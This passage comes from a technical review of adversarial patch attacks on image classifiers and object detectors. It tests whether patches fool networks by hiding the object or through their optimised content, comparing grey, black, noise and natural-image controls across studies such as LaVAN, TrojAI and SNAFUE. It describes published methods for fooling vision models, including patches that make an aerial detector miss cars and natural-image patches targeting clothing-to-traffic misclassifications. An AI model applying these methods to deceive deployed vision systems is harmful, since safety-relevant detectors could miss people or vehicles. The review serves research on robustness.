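Yang and colleagues infer from these results that one-colour patches fail as targeted attacks because they remove information without adding any, but their numbers don't quite support this.

Choosing the colour of a one-colour patch reduced the area needed for untargeted attacks from 6.67% to 5.37%, averaged over four networks. Yang and colleagues took this as a reason to try more complex patches. It also suggests that a plain rectangle adds content of its own, because its colour should not matter if it only removed information.

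One-colour patches also reached the target on 25.9% of images, compared with 0.1% for unpatched images. That rate is low for an attack but high for patches that supposedly add nothing. One possible reason is that the rectangles hid the source object and left something that supported the target. Another is that their colours and outlines resembled the target. Optimising the colour hardly helped the random search, which reached the target on 23.2% of images with grey rectangles and 24.8% with optimised colours. But those rectangles covered about 70% of the picture, so what remained was closer to a small crop than to a patched photograph. The reinforcement learning program achieved a similar rate with only 18.45% covered. Without a grey version of that targeted attack, nobody can tell how much of its success came from colour.

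It is also risky to compare success rates from attacks that ran under different limits. Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of attacks that don't need a network's weights, give the example of one attack with a 92.2% success rate and another with 100%. The first had to keep its changes within a fixed size and the second did not, so the second isn't necessarily stronger. They classify PatchAttack as having no limit of this kind either. Its three fills differ in several ways besides content:

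- One-colour attacks used exactly three rectangles, while targeted textured attacks used up to ten squares.
- The reward penalised area for one-colour patches but not for textured ones.
- The program searched for positions separately for each fill, so the patches covered different pixels.
- Attacks used different numbers of queries. The targeted colour attack needed 28,361 per image on average, and the one with 2% textured squares needed 15,728.

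Some of these differences favour the one-colour patches, which covered more of the image and used more queries but still did far worse. Yang and colleagues also ruled out the search algorithm as the cause by using the random search for both fills. In that comparison, one-colour patches reached the target on 24.8% of images while covering 69.63% of the area, and textured patches reached it on 99.8% while covering 10.89%. The number of patches still differed, but a difference that large is hard to explain without the content of the patches.

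So the comparison is good evidence that content matters for targeted attacks, but it can't show how much of any attack's effect comes from covering. To measure that, Yang and colleagues would have needed a blank patch of equal area at the same position. They could have painted the textured squares in each finished image grey and queried the network once more. This would have separated the effect of covering from the effect of content, though the earlier objection that grey is not neutral would still apply.

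In another experiment, which partly fills the gap, they used the method of Brown and colleagues to make a patch for each of the 1,000 classes, optimised on VGG19 and covering 8.95% of the image. These patches made VGG19 predict the target class for 98.2% of images and reduced its accuracy to 0.2%. The four other networks predicted the target class for at most 1.7% of images, and their accuracy fell by only 10 to 16 points, although the patches covered just as much of the image. If VGG19 tolerates covering about as well as the other networks do, covering explains only a small part of its loss of accuracy, and the rest depends on content tuned to VGG19.

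### Grey patches at the same position

The "rectangular occlusion attack" in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) produces the missing control as a by-product. The algorithm first slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position where it does the most harm, then keeps it there and optimises the pixels inside it. An experimenter who records the margin before the attack and after each step gets the removal effect and the content effect for the same pixels. The design favours occlusion, because the algorithm chooses the position where a grey rectangle does the most harm rather than the one where optimised content would, so a large content effect would be more convincing.

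Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, used a matched grey patch in a different task, finding a person in a picture and drawing a box around them. Six of the eleven models they tested were object detectors, which are built for this task, and five were vision-language models, which answer a written request for the box. For each model, they optimised one patch to stop the model finding people. They pasted it on the middle of the person's body, leaving the head and limbs visible. The patch's sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. They repeated the test with a grey patch of the same size in the same place.

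A model fails on an image if its box overlaps the true one too little. Liang and colleagues counted these failures only within $G$, the set of images on which the model still found the person behind the grey patch:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{\text{images in } G \text{ on which the model fails with the adversarial patch}}{\text{all images in } G}$$

They call this the conditional attack success rate. Suppose a grey patch causes failures on 60 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch causes failures on the same 60 and on 30 others. The ordinary success rate is 90%, which includes the 60 failures that covering alone would have caused. Subtracting those gives 30%, but this understates the patch's strength, because only 40 images were left for it to break. The conditional rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

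On ordinary photographs, the conditional rate ranged from 9.2% for MiniCPM-V 4.6, a vision-language model, to 78.3% for YOLO11s, a detector. Every model therefore failed on some images where covering the same pixels with grey had not caused a failure. The grey control, which PatchAttack lacked, shows that the patch's content was necessary for those failures.

Liang and colleagues go further and say that occlusion alone contributes almost nothing to the conditional rate. That is true of failures that a grey patch would cause by itself, but covering can still cause much of the drop in confidence in the failures that are counted. YOLO11s reports a person only if its confidence is at least 0.5. If a grey patch lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.52 and the adversarial content lowers it further to 0.45, the failure counts fully towards the conditional rate, although most of the drop came from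 covering. Reporting the confidence under both patches would separate the two contributions.

### Black squares, noise and unfamiliar signs

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, compares optimised patches with three controls other than grey: a black patch, a patch of random noise, and a picture of a sign that was not among the model's classes. It tests the patches at several sizes, on the object and in the background, which is close to the two-by-two design.

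The optimised patch did best everywhere. In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign had some effect, but much less than the optimised patch. On the object, all three controls had more effect, and black was the most effective of the three. As the patches became smaller, success rates for noise and the unfamiliar sign were almost always below 10%, while black still worked in some attacks.

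These results would be expected if both explanations are partly right. Plain patches worked only where they covered the object, as the occlusion explanation predicts, and optimised patches did better than plain ones even in the background. But the noise, black and sign patches hid the same pixels and did different amounts of harm, so none of them isolates the effect of covering the object.

Unoptimised fills also have no consistent order of harm. In *OASIC*, occluders with the texture of vegetation or rubble harmed classification more than plain grey or smoke, whereas in the TrojAI tests plain black did more harm than noise. Detectors can also be sensitive to noise. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a faster way to generate patches for adversarial training, reports a success rate of 52.5% for random noise before that training and 17.8% after it. An experimenter who saw only an optimised patch's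 success rate on a detector without adversarial training could easily attribute damage to the patch's design that noise would also have caused.

### Control patches on and around vehicles

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained to find cars in aerial images. They tested three arrangements: a patch on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and one strip on each side of it. The control for each was an unoptimised, random patch in the same arrangement.

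They measured the average percentage drop in objectness, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. They also measured mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well the detector finds all the cars without false alarms, with 100% as the best score. The optimised patches in this table are the ones they trained without simulated weather, which reduced objectness the most.

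| Position | Patch | mAP | Drop in objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22% | – |
| On the roof | Random | 20.01% | 29.06% |
| On the roof | Optimised | 5.98% | 72.59% |
| Around the car | Random | 27.28% | 20.65% |
| Around the car | Optimised | 7.46% | 85.51% |
| On two sides | Random | 39.65% | 15.66% |
| On two sides | Optimised | 10.85% | 67.43% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised pattern caused most of the damage, rather than "simple occlusion or patch placement alone". The objectness scores support this conclusion. On the roof, the random patch had 40% of the optimised patch's effect, and in the other two positions it had less than 25%.

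The mAP results for the roof suggest the opposite. The optimised patch lowered mAP by about 50 points, and the random patch lowered it by 36, or 72% as much. The random patch's share was 59% for the strips around the car and 37% for the two side strips. A moderate loss of confidence can make a detector lose many of its correct boxes, which leaves fewer for a further loss to remove. The share of the effect due to the pattern therefore depends on the measure, and for the roof it falls from most of the effect to about a quarter when mAP is used.

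Occlusion does not explain all of the random patch's effect. Random strips placed around the car covered none of it, yet they still lowered mAP by 29 points. They may have hidden useful context, such as the road surface and shadows, or their unfamiliar pattern may have disturbed the detector. A grey control might have helped separate these possibilities. Woo and Lee tested the random patches only in digital images, so there is no such comparison for the printed patches they photographed from the air.

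Another of their experiments bears on whether a plain colour can have an effect of its own. During optimisation they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes a patch smoother and easier to print. At their usual setting, strips around the car reduced objectness by 79.37%. When they made the penalty 16 times as strong, the pattern became almost a single colour but still reduced objectness by 47.19%. Random strips in the same arrangement reduced it by 20.65%. All of these strips hid the same stretch of road, so the difference between the nearly plain strips and the random ones must come from what was in them.

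A plain colour doesn't always have this effect. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) studies small patches that make a classifier change its answer from "no car" to "car" when pasted into a picture. As a control, it shuffles the pixels inside each patch, which keeps the colours but destroys the pattern, or replaces them all with their average colour. Both versions changed the answer much less often than the originals, and less often than even randomly chosen patches. The average colour was therefore not the cue in those patches. Woo and Lee's smooth strips differ in that their colour was optimised against the detector.

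## Patches that hide little or nothing of the object

If a patch works only by covering the object, it should fail when it leaves the object visible. Several groups have made patches that do this, usually to build a stealthier attack rather than to test an explanation. They moved the patch towards the edge of the picture, put the adversarial pattern in an added border, or made the patch faint enough for the object to show through. The toaster sticker also lay beside the banana, but one pair of photographs can't show how often such a patch succeeds.

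### LaVAN: small patches near the corners

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tried to fool Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, without touching the main object in the photograph. Their patches were much smaller than the one Brown and colleagues had used, measuring 42 by 42 pixels in photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 2% of the image. They put the patches near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the object.

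Karmon and colleagues raised the margin directly. At each step, they changed the patch's pixels to raise the target logit and lower the logit of whichever class was leading. In one version of the attack, the pixels had to stay within the range of an ordinary image. In the other, they could take any value, which the paper compares to shining a very bright light into someone's eye. Photographs don't contain values outside the ordinary range, so success with them is weaker evidence about what the network learned from photographs.

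Karmon and colleagues began with patches made for a single image and position, with unrestricted pixel values. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases. The target was the top prediction, at any confidence, in 91% of cases, and the network stopped predicting the source class in 98%. Their counts differ slightly between passages. They mention both 100 and 110 cases, and later report 75 successes out of 100.

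When these patches were shifted by a single pixel, they stopped working, and the network went back to predicting the source class with high confidence. Occlusion does not easily explain this, because the shifted patch still hides about 98% of the same pixels. Nor does a learned association with a texture or colour, since the shift changes neither. The patches probably relied on exact alignment with the network's filters and the surrounding pixels. They also failed when moved to another image, unless a wide border of the original image moved with them. The patches' content was therefore decisive, but it was not a cue that people would associate with the target.

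Karmon and colleagues made universal patches with nearly the same method as Brown and colleagues, using a random image and a random position at each step. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom-right corner of 100 new images.

| Pixel values | Target with at least 90% confidence | Target came first | Source class lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
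| Valid | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

With valid pixel values, about 94% of the errors (74.1 out of 78.9) went to the one class out of 1,000 that the attacker had chosen in advance. Hiding a corner of the background might change a close decision, but the network would then usually choose the class already in second place.

Results varied widely with the target class. On images of bananas, the network gave "baseball" an average score of 0.98 with the baseball patch, but gave "volcano" only 0.06 with the volcano patch. If both patches lay in the same places, they hid the same pixels, so hiding the object can't explain the difference. Karmon and colleagues suspect that classes with a global structure, such as volcanoes, are harder targets than classes with a local one, such as baseballs. For a few source classes, almost every patch failed. On images of academic gowns, only the baseball patch produced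 an average score above 0.02 for its target.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of occlusion. Karmon and colleagues write that their patches covered no part of the main object, but they put the patches in the corners because the object was unlikely to be there, and they do not report checking each image. They also did not test a blank patch for comparison. In the TrojAI tests, which used other models, black patches in the background had no effect at any size, so hiding a corner is unlikely to explain success rates this high.

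In another test, they slid the universal patches with unrestricted values across each image in steps of two pixels. The target scored at least 0.9 at 83% of positions, compared with 43% of attempts in the corner. Many of these positions lie on the object, so covering could explain the higher figure. But if it did, the source class should have survived less often in the sliding test than in the corner, and instead it survived at 3% of positions in the sliding test and never in the corner. Patches in the corner may just be less effective at raising the target logit.

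### How a corner patch can change the answer

A small pattern in a corner can outweigh a whole object because of how classifiers combine evidence from different positions. The last convolutional layers of Inception v3 produce a grid of 8 by 8 positions, with a list of features at each. The network averages these lists over all 64 positions, a step called global average pooling, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so the logit is also an average of local scores:

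$$z_k = b_k + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k \cdot h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of features at position $i$, $N$ is the number of positions, $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The average doesn't depend on which positions have high local scores. The features can't be negative but have no fixed upper limit, so a pattern tuned to drive them up can outweigh many positions with ordinary values. Suppose the margin is −5 and a patch affects only four of the 64 positions. For the target to outscore the source, its local score minus the source's has to rise by more than 80 at each of the four, since 4 × 80 / 64 = 5.

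A patch usually affects more positions than the ones directly above it. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence its value, and it grows with every layer. If a unit's receptive field is $r$ pixels wide, then a unit in the next layer has one of width

$$r' = r + (f - 1)\,d$$

where $f$ is the width of the filter and $d$ the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions. In VGG16, each three-by-three filter adds $2d$, each pooling step adds $d$, and $d$ doubles after every pooling step. The width is 3 pixels after the first layer and 196 after the last convolutional layer, in an image 224 pixels wide. A unit at the centre of the grid can therefore respond to part of a 42-pixel patch in the corner. VGG16 learns separate weights for each position instead of averaging, but it also adds up evidence from the whole grid.

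Wide receptive fields also help explain how a patch beside the banana can lower the banana logit. A unit centred on the banana can receive input from a patch in the corner of the image, and that input may weaken the unit's response.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested this on YOLOv2, a detector that predicts a class and a box for objects at each position of a grid. They put a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel images and optimised it to lower the score of one class wherever an object of that class appeared. For each class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, a check missing from LaVAN. They also ignored false detections at the patch, so it could not succeed merely by attracting detections.

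The detector's mean average precision was 76.0% without a patch, 76.3% with a white patch, 76.2% with random noise and 75.9% with an out-of-context patch. The adversarial patch reduced it to 55.4%. These are the two "beside the object" cases of the two-by-two design. Covering the corner had almost no effect, so the drop came from the adversarial patch's content, as the network-bias explanation predicts.

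Saha and colleagues then narrowed the receptive fields by replacing the filters in the later layers with one-by-one filters, which cover a single position. The attack no longer had any effect: the network scored 59.6% both with and without the patch. This is good evidence that the patch had worked through the wide receptive fields. The change was a poor defence, though, because the original network scored 76.9% on the same unpatched images.

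They conclude that the attack exploits the detector's use of context. The result with the narrowed network supports this insofar as it shows that the attack needs information from outside the object to reach the object's position. It doesn't show that the patch imitates a context the detector learned to associate with the object's absence. The out-of-context patch had almost no effect, so unusual surroundings alone were not enough.

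### A border that hides nothing

A corner patch still replaces some background. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) instead added the same thin border around every image, leaving all the original pixels in place. The border is therefore not strictly a patch, but its removal effect is zero by construction. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which was 76.13% without a border.

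| Border | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Random noise | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Optimised, added around the image | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Optimised, added around a slightly shrunken image | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Optimised, covering the image's edge | 43.78% | 3.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |

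An optimised border two pixels wide on each side almost eliminated correct answers, although it hid nothing. If patches worked only by occlusion, the border would have had no effect. Żołna and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with four-pixel borders for eight target classes. On average, the network classified 99.66% of images as the target class, and the lowest rate for any of the eight was 99.15%.

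The last two rows compare borders of the same size and content. One surrounds a photograph shrunk to make room, while the other covers the photograph's outermost pixels. The covering border did slightly less damage, perhaps because Żołna and colleagues had optimised it for the shrunken images. Covering the edge pixels gave the attack no visible advantage, though those pixels rarely contain much of the object.

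The black border removed nothing from the picture but still lowered accuracy by three to four points. In an ordinary experiment with a blank control patch, a loss that size would count as an effect of removing part of the picture. A border touches all four sides, so a single blank square may do less harm, as the white patch in the detector test suggests.

Żołna and colleagues noticed that the untargeted borders usually made the network classify images as "maypole", and they suspect that this class is easy to imitate because maypoles are colourful. If so, the borders exploit a learned association between maypoles and colour. They did not test this, which they could have done by rearranging the border's pixels while keeping its colours.

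Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, covered little of the object in another way, by changing 50 scattered pixels out of 50,176, about 0.1% of the image. Their algorithm tries random changes to the positions and colours of these pixels and keeps the ones that lower the source class's logit relative to that of the strongest other class. With these changes, a version of VGG16 was wrong on 98.2% of the test photographs and ResNet-50 on 95.8%, including photographs they already misclassified. The pixels could lie on the object, but a single pixel hides almost nothing when its neighbours are still visible. These untargeted attacks show that an attacker can stop the network from choosing the source class without covering much of the object, but they don't show that the new answer follows from any recognisable cue.

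### How success varies with position

Kimhi and colleagues built a dataset, PatchMap, to find where in an image a patch does the most harm. Their design was to paste ten published patches into 50,000 ImageNet images at every second pixel in each direction, at sizes of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, and record ResNet-50's prediction each time. That would take about 19 billion runs of the network. They report about 110 million in one place and 150 million in another, so they can't have tested every position for every image, patch and size.

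The success rate depended heavily on where the patch was placed. The full-size "plate" patch succeeded 39% of the time at random positions, but for 84% of images at least one position worked. For a patch targeting "electric guitar", the figures were 32% and 94%. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, at least one position worked for 69% of images with the plate patch and 71% with the guitar patch. A patch of that size covers about 0.2% of the image, not the 2% that Kimhi and colleagues give.

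The best-position figures need careful interpretation, because a search over thousands of positions will find a success on any image where the network was nearly undecided. A grey square would also succeed somewhere on some of these images, as grey rectangles did in PatchAttack's searches. Kimhi and colleagues' maps have no blank control, so they don't separate the effect of covering part of the image from the effect of the patch's content.

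The maps give some support to the occlusion explanation. Most of the positions where the patch lowered confidence the most were on the object, although much of the object was not especially vulnerable. Placing the patch where a second network detected an object with the highest confidence raised the success rate over random placement by two to seven percentage points, depending on the classifier, patch and size. (Kimhi and colleagues report an average gain of eight points, but no row of their results shows a gain that large.) Random positions often fall on the object too, so this comparison understates how much more effective a patch is on the object than beside it.

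PatchMap's published files contain the class the network chose at each position, so a reader could still count how often the plate patch led to "plate" on the object and in the background. A second set of maps, made with grey squares instead of patches, would give the removal effect at every position.

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) made patches for 100 target classes against ResNet-50. For each image, they computed a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel matters for the class of the unpatched image. They optimised some patches for the most salient place in each image, some for the least salient place and some for random places, then tested each patch in all three kinds of place. The table gives the average rate at which the network classified patched images as the target class, for 15 target classes of medium difficulty and for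 the 15 hardest.

| Targets | Optimised for | Tested on most salient | Tested at random | Tested on least salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Middle 15 | Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middle 15 | Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Hardest 15 | Most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | Random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | Least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

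Patches optimised for random positions worked best when placed on the most salient part of the image, as the occlusion explanation predicts. Fendley and colleagues describe the gain as slight and not statistically significant, but for the hardest targets, patches in the most salient positions succeeded nearly twice as often as those in the least salient.

The patches optimised for the least salient places are much harder to explain by occlusion. For the hardest targets, they reached 49.7% in those places but only 25.6% on the most salient part, where they also covered the best evidence for the source class. They even did slightly better in the least salient places than the patches optimised for salient places did in salient ones. If patches worked mainly by covering the object, those over unimportant pixels should do clearly worse.

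Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The least salient places may often be near the edges of photographs, so a patch optimised for them would face less variety and could adapt to it. A place with low saliency can also overlap the object. Occlusion alone still would not explain the results, but both points make it harder to estimate the size of the covering effect from the table.

### Patches that leave the object visible

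Fendley and colleagues also made semi-transparent patches. They replaced the usual mask of zeros and ones with a mask $M$ whose values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that each patched pixel is a blend:

$$x'_{ij} = M_{ij}\, p_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij})\, x_{ij}$$

The patch $p$ is opaque where $M_{ij} = 1$ and invisible where $M_{ij} = 0$. They optimised the pattern and the mask together, with a penalty on the average opacity. The patches were 40% to 50% as wide as the image. For each patch, they made a smaller, opaque control with the same target and the same total opacity. For example, the control for a see-through patch with an average opacity of one quarter would be half as wide.

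The large see-through patches generally did better than the small opaque ones. So a patch can work without fully covering the pixels beneath it, and concentrating the same opacity in a smaller area gave no advantage. This is only moderate evidence against occlusion. Blending lowers the object's contrast over a wide area, which might weaken the source logit, and the mask can still be almost opaque in places. The controls were also optimised for fewer steps. Testing a plain grey pattern with the same mask would have shown how much the fading alone contributes.

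Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches that people could hardly see. They placed each patch, which measured 84 by 84 pixels (14% of the image), on a part of the image that supported the source class. They found these parts with Grad-CAM, then favoured places with a lot of fine variation, where people are less likely to notice changes. The algorithm starts from the original pixels instead of noise. At each step, it penalises visible changes and adjusts each pixel's red, green and blue values together, so that mostly its brightness varies.

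With "toaster" as the target, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 99.1% for VGG16. Two transformers gave similar results. Dutta and Zhang compared the patched area with the original using structural similarity, a standard index on which identical images score 1. Their patches scored between 0.90 and 0.98, while patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues scored 0.01 or less. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an attack that limited how far each pixel could change.

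Blocking the object from view can't explain these results. A person can still see the part of the object under the patch, yet the network classifies the image as a toaster with an average confidence of about 84%. However, a network may rely on fine detail that a person ignores, and a faint change could erase that detail. The attack's objective could have favored such a change, because it rewards a lower probability for the source class as well as a higher one for the target. Dutta and Zhang report the target's confidence but not the two logits, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from losing evidence for the banana and how much from gaining evidence for the toaster.

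It is also uncertain how far these results apply to patches like the toaster sticker. Dutta and Zhang used the network's gradients to make a new patch for each image. Each patch resembles the faint changes that earlier adversarial examples made to the whole image, but is limited to a square. Smaller patches also succeeded less often. In further tests on a transformer, the success rate fell from 99.4% when the patch covered 14% of the image to 72.2% when it covered 2%.

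A similar drop occurs with noise that hides nothing. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, added faint noise to a central region of 50 ImageNet images and varied the region's size. With one common method, the success rate against Inception v3 was 100% when the noise spanned the whole image and 36% when it spanned a quarter. A larger area gives the attacker more pixels to work with, so the advantage of large patches is not evidence that they work by hiding the object.

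### Attacks confined to the background

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, made small changes only to the pixels outside a box that a second network had drawn around the object. Across nine photographs, Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class dropped out of its top ten guesses for all nine. Inception v3 classified a great white shark as a parachute and a triceratops as a coral reef.

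The attack covers nothing, and the background still looks almost the same to a person, so missing context is not a plausible cause either. But the test used only nine images, and the network had already misclassified one of them, a kite, before the attack. The boxes were imperfect, as Rothberg and colleagues acknowledge, so some altered pixels belonged to the objects. The attack also changed about 49% of the pixels on average, far more than a patch does.

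Rothberg and colleagues ran larger tests on small images, treating everything outside the middle as background. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on handwritten digits, but only from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Objects in CIFAR-10 often extend beyond the middle, so the CIFAR-10 test is a weaker test of a background-only attack than the boxes were.

### What covering can still contribute

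These experiments show that a patch can work without covering the object, but covering may still contribute when the patch lies on the object. In the invented banana example, a patch beside the fruit could change the network's answer, and covering the fruit still added 4 points when the patch lay on top.

Keeping the patch off the object also creates a selection effect. The optimisation can use little except the patch's content, so any patch that succeeds must work through its content. PatchAttack, by contrast, can also benefit from covering the object, and its plain grey rectangles were enough for untargeted attacks.

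Covering the object is most likely to matter when the patch's content alone doesn't fool the network. Karmon and colleagues made fourteen universal patches with valid pixel values, and thirteen of them almost never succeeded against "academic gown". Pasting the same patches onto the gown, and separately a grey square of the same size, would show whether hiding part of the gown makes them succeed.

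## Patches made from pictures of real objects

An optimised patch rarely looks like anything in particular, so it is hard to say which part of its content affects the network. An ordinary photograph is a simpler patch because nobody has tuned its pixels against the network and a person can usually say what it shows. Researchers have used such photographs both as controls for optimised patches and as attacks.

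### Photographs of the target class

Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as a control, and it did much worse than their optimised patch. They resized both to cover various fractions of the image, pasted them at random positions in random ImageNet photographs, and tested 400 photographs at every size.

At a given size, the picture and the patch cover the same number of pixels, and their positions are sampled in the same way. If covering the object were all that mattered, they would work equally well, so the difference in their effect must come from what they show. The result is also evidence against the idea that the patch works only by resembling a toaster, because a picture of a toaster resembles one far more closely.

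Casper and colleagues ran a similar control with many target classes in their 2021 work on interpretable patches. They attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering one sixteenth of the image. For comparison, they pasted in photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, and centre crops of such photographs. The network's mean confidence in the target class was 0.0024 with the whole photographs and 0.0018 with the centre crops.

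These numbers are easier to judge next to what covering alone could produce. The probabilities of the 1,000 classes always add up to one, so for any image $x_r$ with a blank patch

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} p_k(x_r) = 0.001$$

Covering part of the image can move probability from one class to another, but it can't raise the average across classes. If the target is chosen at random, a patch unrelated to it will therefore give it a confidence of about 0.001 on average, however much of the object the patch hides. The photographs of the target averaged about twice that. Ten optimised patches that Casper and colleagues printed and photographed beside everyday objects reached a mean of 0.312. These were the best ten of 100, so 0.312 overstates what a typical patch achieves, but selection is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference.

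The photographs may have raised the target logit even though confidence in the target stayed low. Suppose the target logit starts 10 points below the source logit, which gives the target a probability of about 0.005%. A photograph that raises the target logit by 4 points brings that probability to only 0.25%, roughly the mean confidence Casper and colleagues found. The same mean could come from a few complete successes among hundreds of failures. So the control shows that a small picture of the target seldom outweighs the object already in the image, but it doesn't show that the picture has no effect on the target logit.

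Size could be part of the reason, because a photograph shrunk to a quarter of its width loses fine detail, and ImageNet classifiers learn mostly from objects that take up more of the picture. The centre crops are a partial check on this because they show a smaller part of the object at a larger scale. They did no better, but they may miss the part that identifies the object.

### From a generated patch to a traffic light

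If a photograph of the target seldom works, a photograph of something else might seem even less promising. Yet Casper and colleagues turned a bee into a fly with a picture of a traffic light. This was a copy/paste attack, which inserts one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification, and it took the following steps:

1. They chose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
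2. They made patches that turn bees in general into flies. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they adjusted the internal values of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. This tends to produce recognisable shapes and surfaces rather than noise.
3. They looked through the patches for anything that resembled a real object, and noticed coloured circles.
4. They found ordinary pictures with that feature, including one of a traffic light. They allowed themselves ten candidate pictures for this attack.
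5. They pasted the picture into 50 photographs of bees and recorded the network's answers.

In one example, the network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the version with the traffic light as a fly with 97% confidence.

The last two steps test whether the generated patches fool the network through features that people can name or through what Casper and colleagues call "hidden motifs". A patch with coloured circles might also contain a faint pattern that nobody notices, and that pattern alone might cause the error. The photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles too, but no optimiser has put a hidden pattern into it. If the photograph produces the same error, a hidden pattern isn't necessary.

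This is a sensible test of an interpretation, but it leaves open what the traffic light does. "Fly" is a natural second choice for a picture of a bee. Before the attack, "bee" had 55%, so "fly" had at most 45%, and perhaps nearly that much. Hiding the bee's stripes might then be enough to put "fly" first, even if the network doesn't associate flies with traffic lights. The 97% is harder to explain this way, since it implies a margin of at least 3.5, but nobody knows how much a grey square in the same place would have changed the margin.

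Two other results also make a direct association between traffic lights and flies less likely. Casper and colleagues generated images that maximised the "fly" output with no bee in the picture, and found little in them that looked like a traffic light. The patches they made to get traffic lights classified as flies also looked different from the ones for bees. They think the combination of bee features and coloured balls produces the "fly" output. That is possible, but the traffic light might also lower the bee logit, either by covering the bee or by weakening the network's response to it.

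The evidence is also selective. For each attack, the paper shows the six source images, out of 50, on which the target's confidence rose most. These examples show that the error can occur, but not how often.

### SNAFUE: an automatic search for natural patches

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search so that it no longer needed a person. Their method, SNAFUE ("Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings"), represents each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are the activations in the layer just before the output of the network under attack, a ResNet-18.

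For each pair of source and target classes, SNAFUE first generates 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten that work best. It runs each of these patches alone through the ResNet-18 and records the embedding. It does the same for a pool of natural images, including photographs of objects, scenes and surfaces. The paper reports 265,457 images in the pool, but the sources it lists add up to about 20,000 fewer.

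Not everything in a synthetic patch's embedding matters to the attack. SNAFUE therefore gives more weight to the features that the ten patches have in common. If feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across the patches, its weight is essentially

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

A feature with the same value in all ten patches has a weight of 1, and one that varies by as much as its mean has a weight of 0. More successful patches also count for more. SNAFUE then computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each natural image and each synthetic patch, and keeps the 300 natural images closest to any of the patches. It leaves out images for which the network's top ten predictions include the target class, since finding a picture of the target would be uninteresting.

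In the last step, SNAFUE screens the 300 images by pasting each one at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeping the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the final success rates come from the same photographs. This probably makes the selected patches look somewhat more effective than they are.

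With this procedure, Casper and colleagues reproduced all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Then, for each of the 1,000 classes, they chose as targets the five classes that the network confused with it most, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. As a control, they cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion, and 10.4% of those reached that rate.

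This control did much better than the centre crops in the 2021 tests, but the two results are compatible. The 2021 tests used random target classes, while this one used the classes the network was already most likely to choose by mistake. Its patches were also larger, and screening kept only the best ones. Pieces of a picture of the target can evidently change the network's classification when the two classes are already close.

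Distant classes gave a very different result. Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing, such as "academic gown" and "jersey", with ten traffic-related targets, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". They chose these because a car could cause an accident if its network overlooked a pedestrian. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source images, while the synthetic patches usually did.

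This is good evidence that the synthetic patches did not work by occlusion. The natural patches were the same size and were also placed at random, so they hid just as much clothing on average, but they almost never made the network classify it as a fire engine or a street sign. The synthetic patches must therefore have worked because of something in their content that the matching photographs mostly lacked, even though the two had similar embeddings.

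### The missing blank patch

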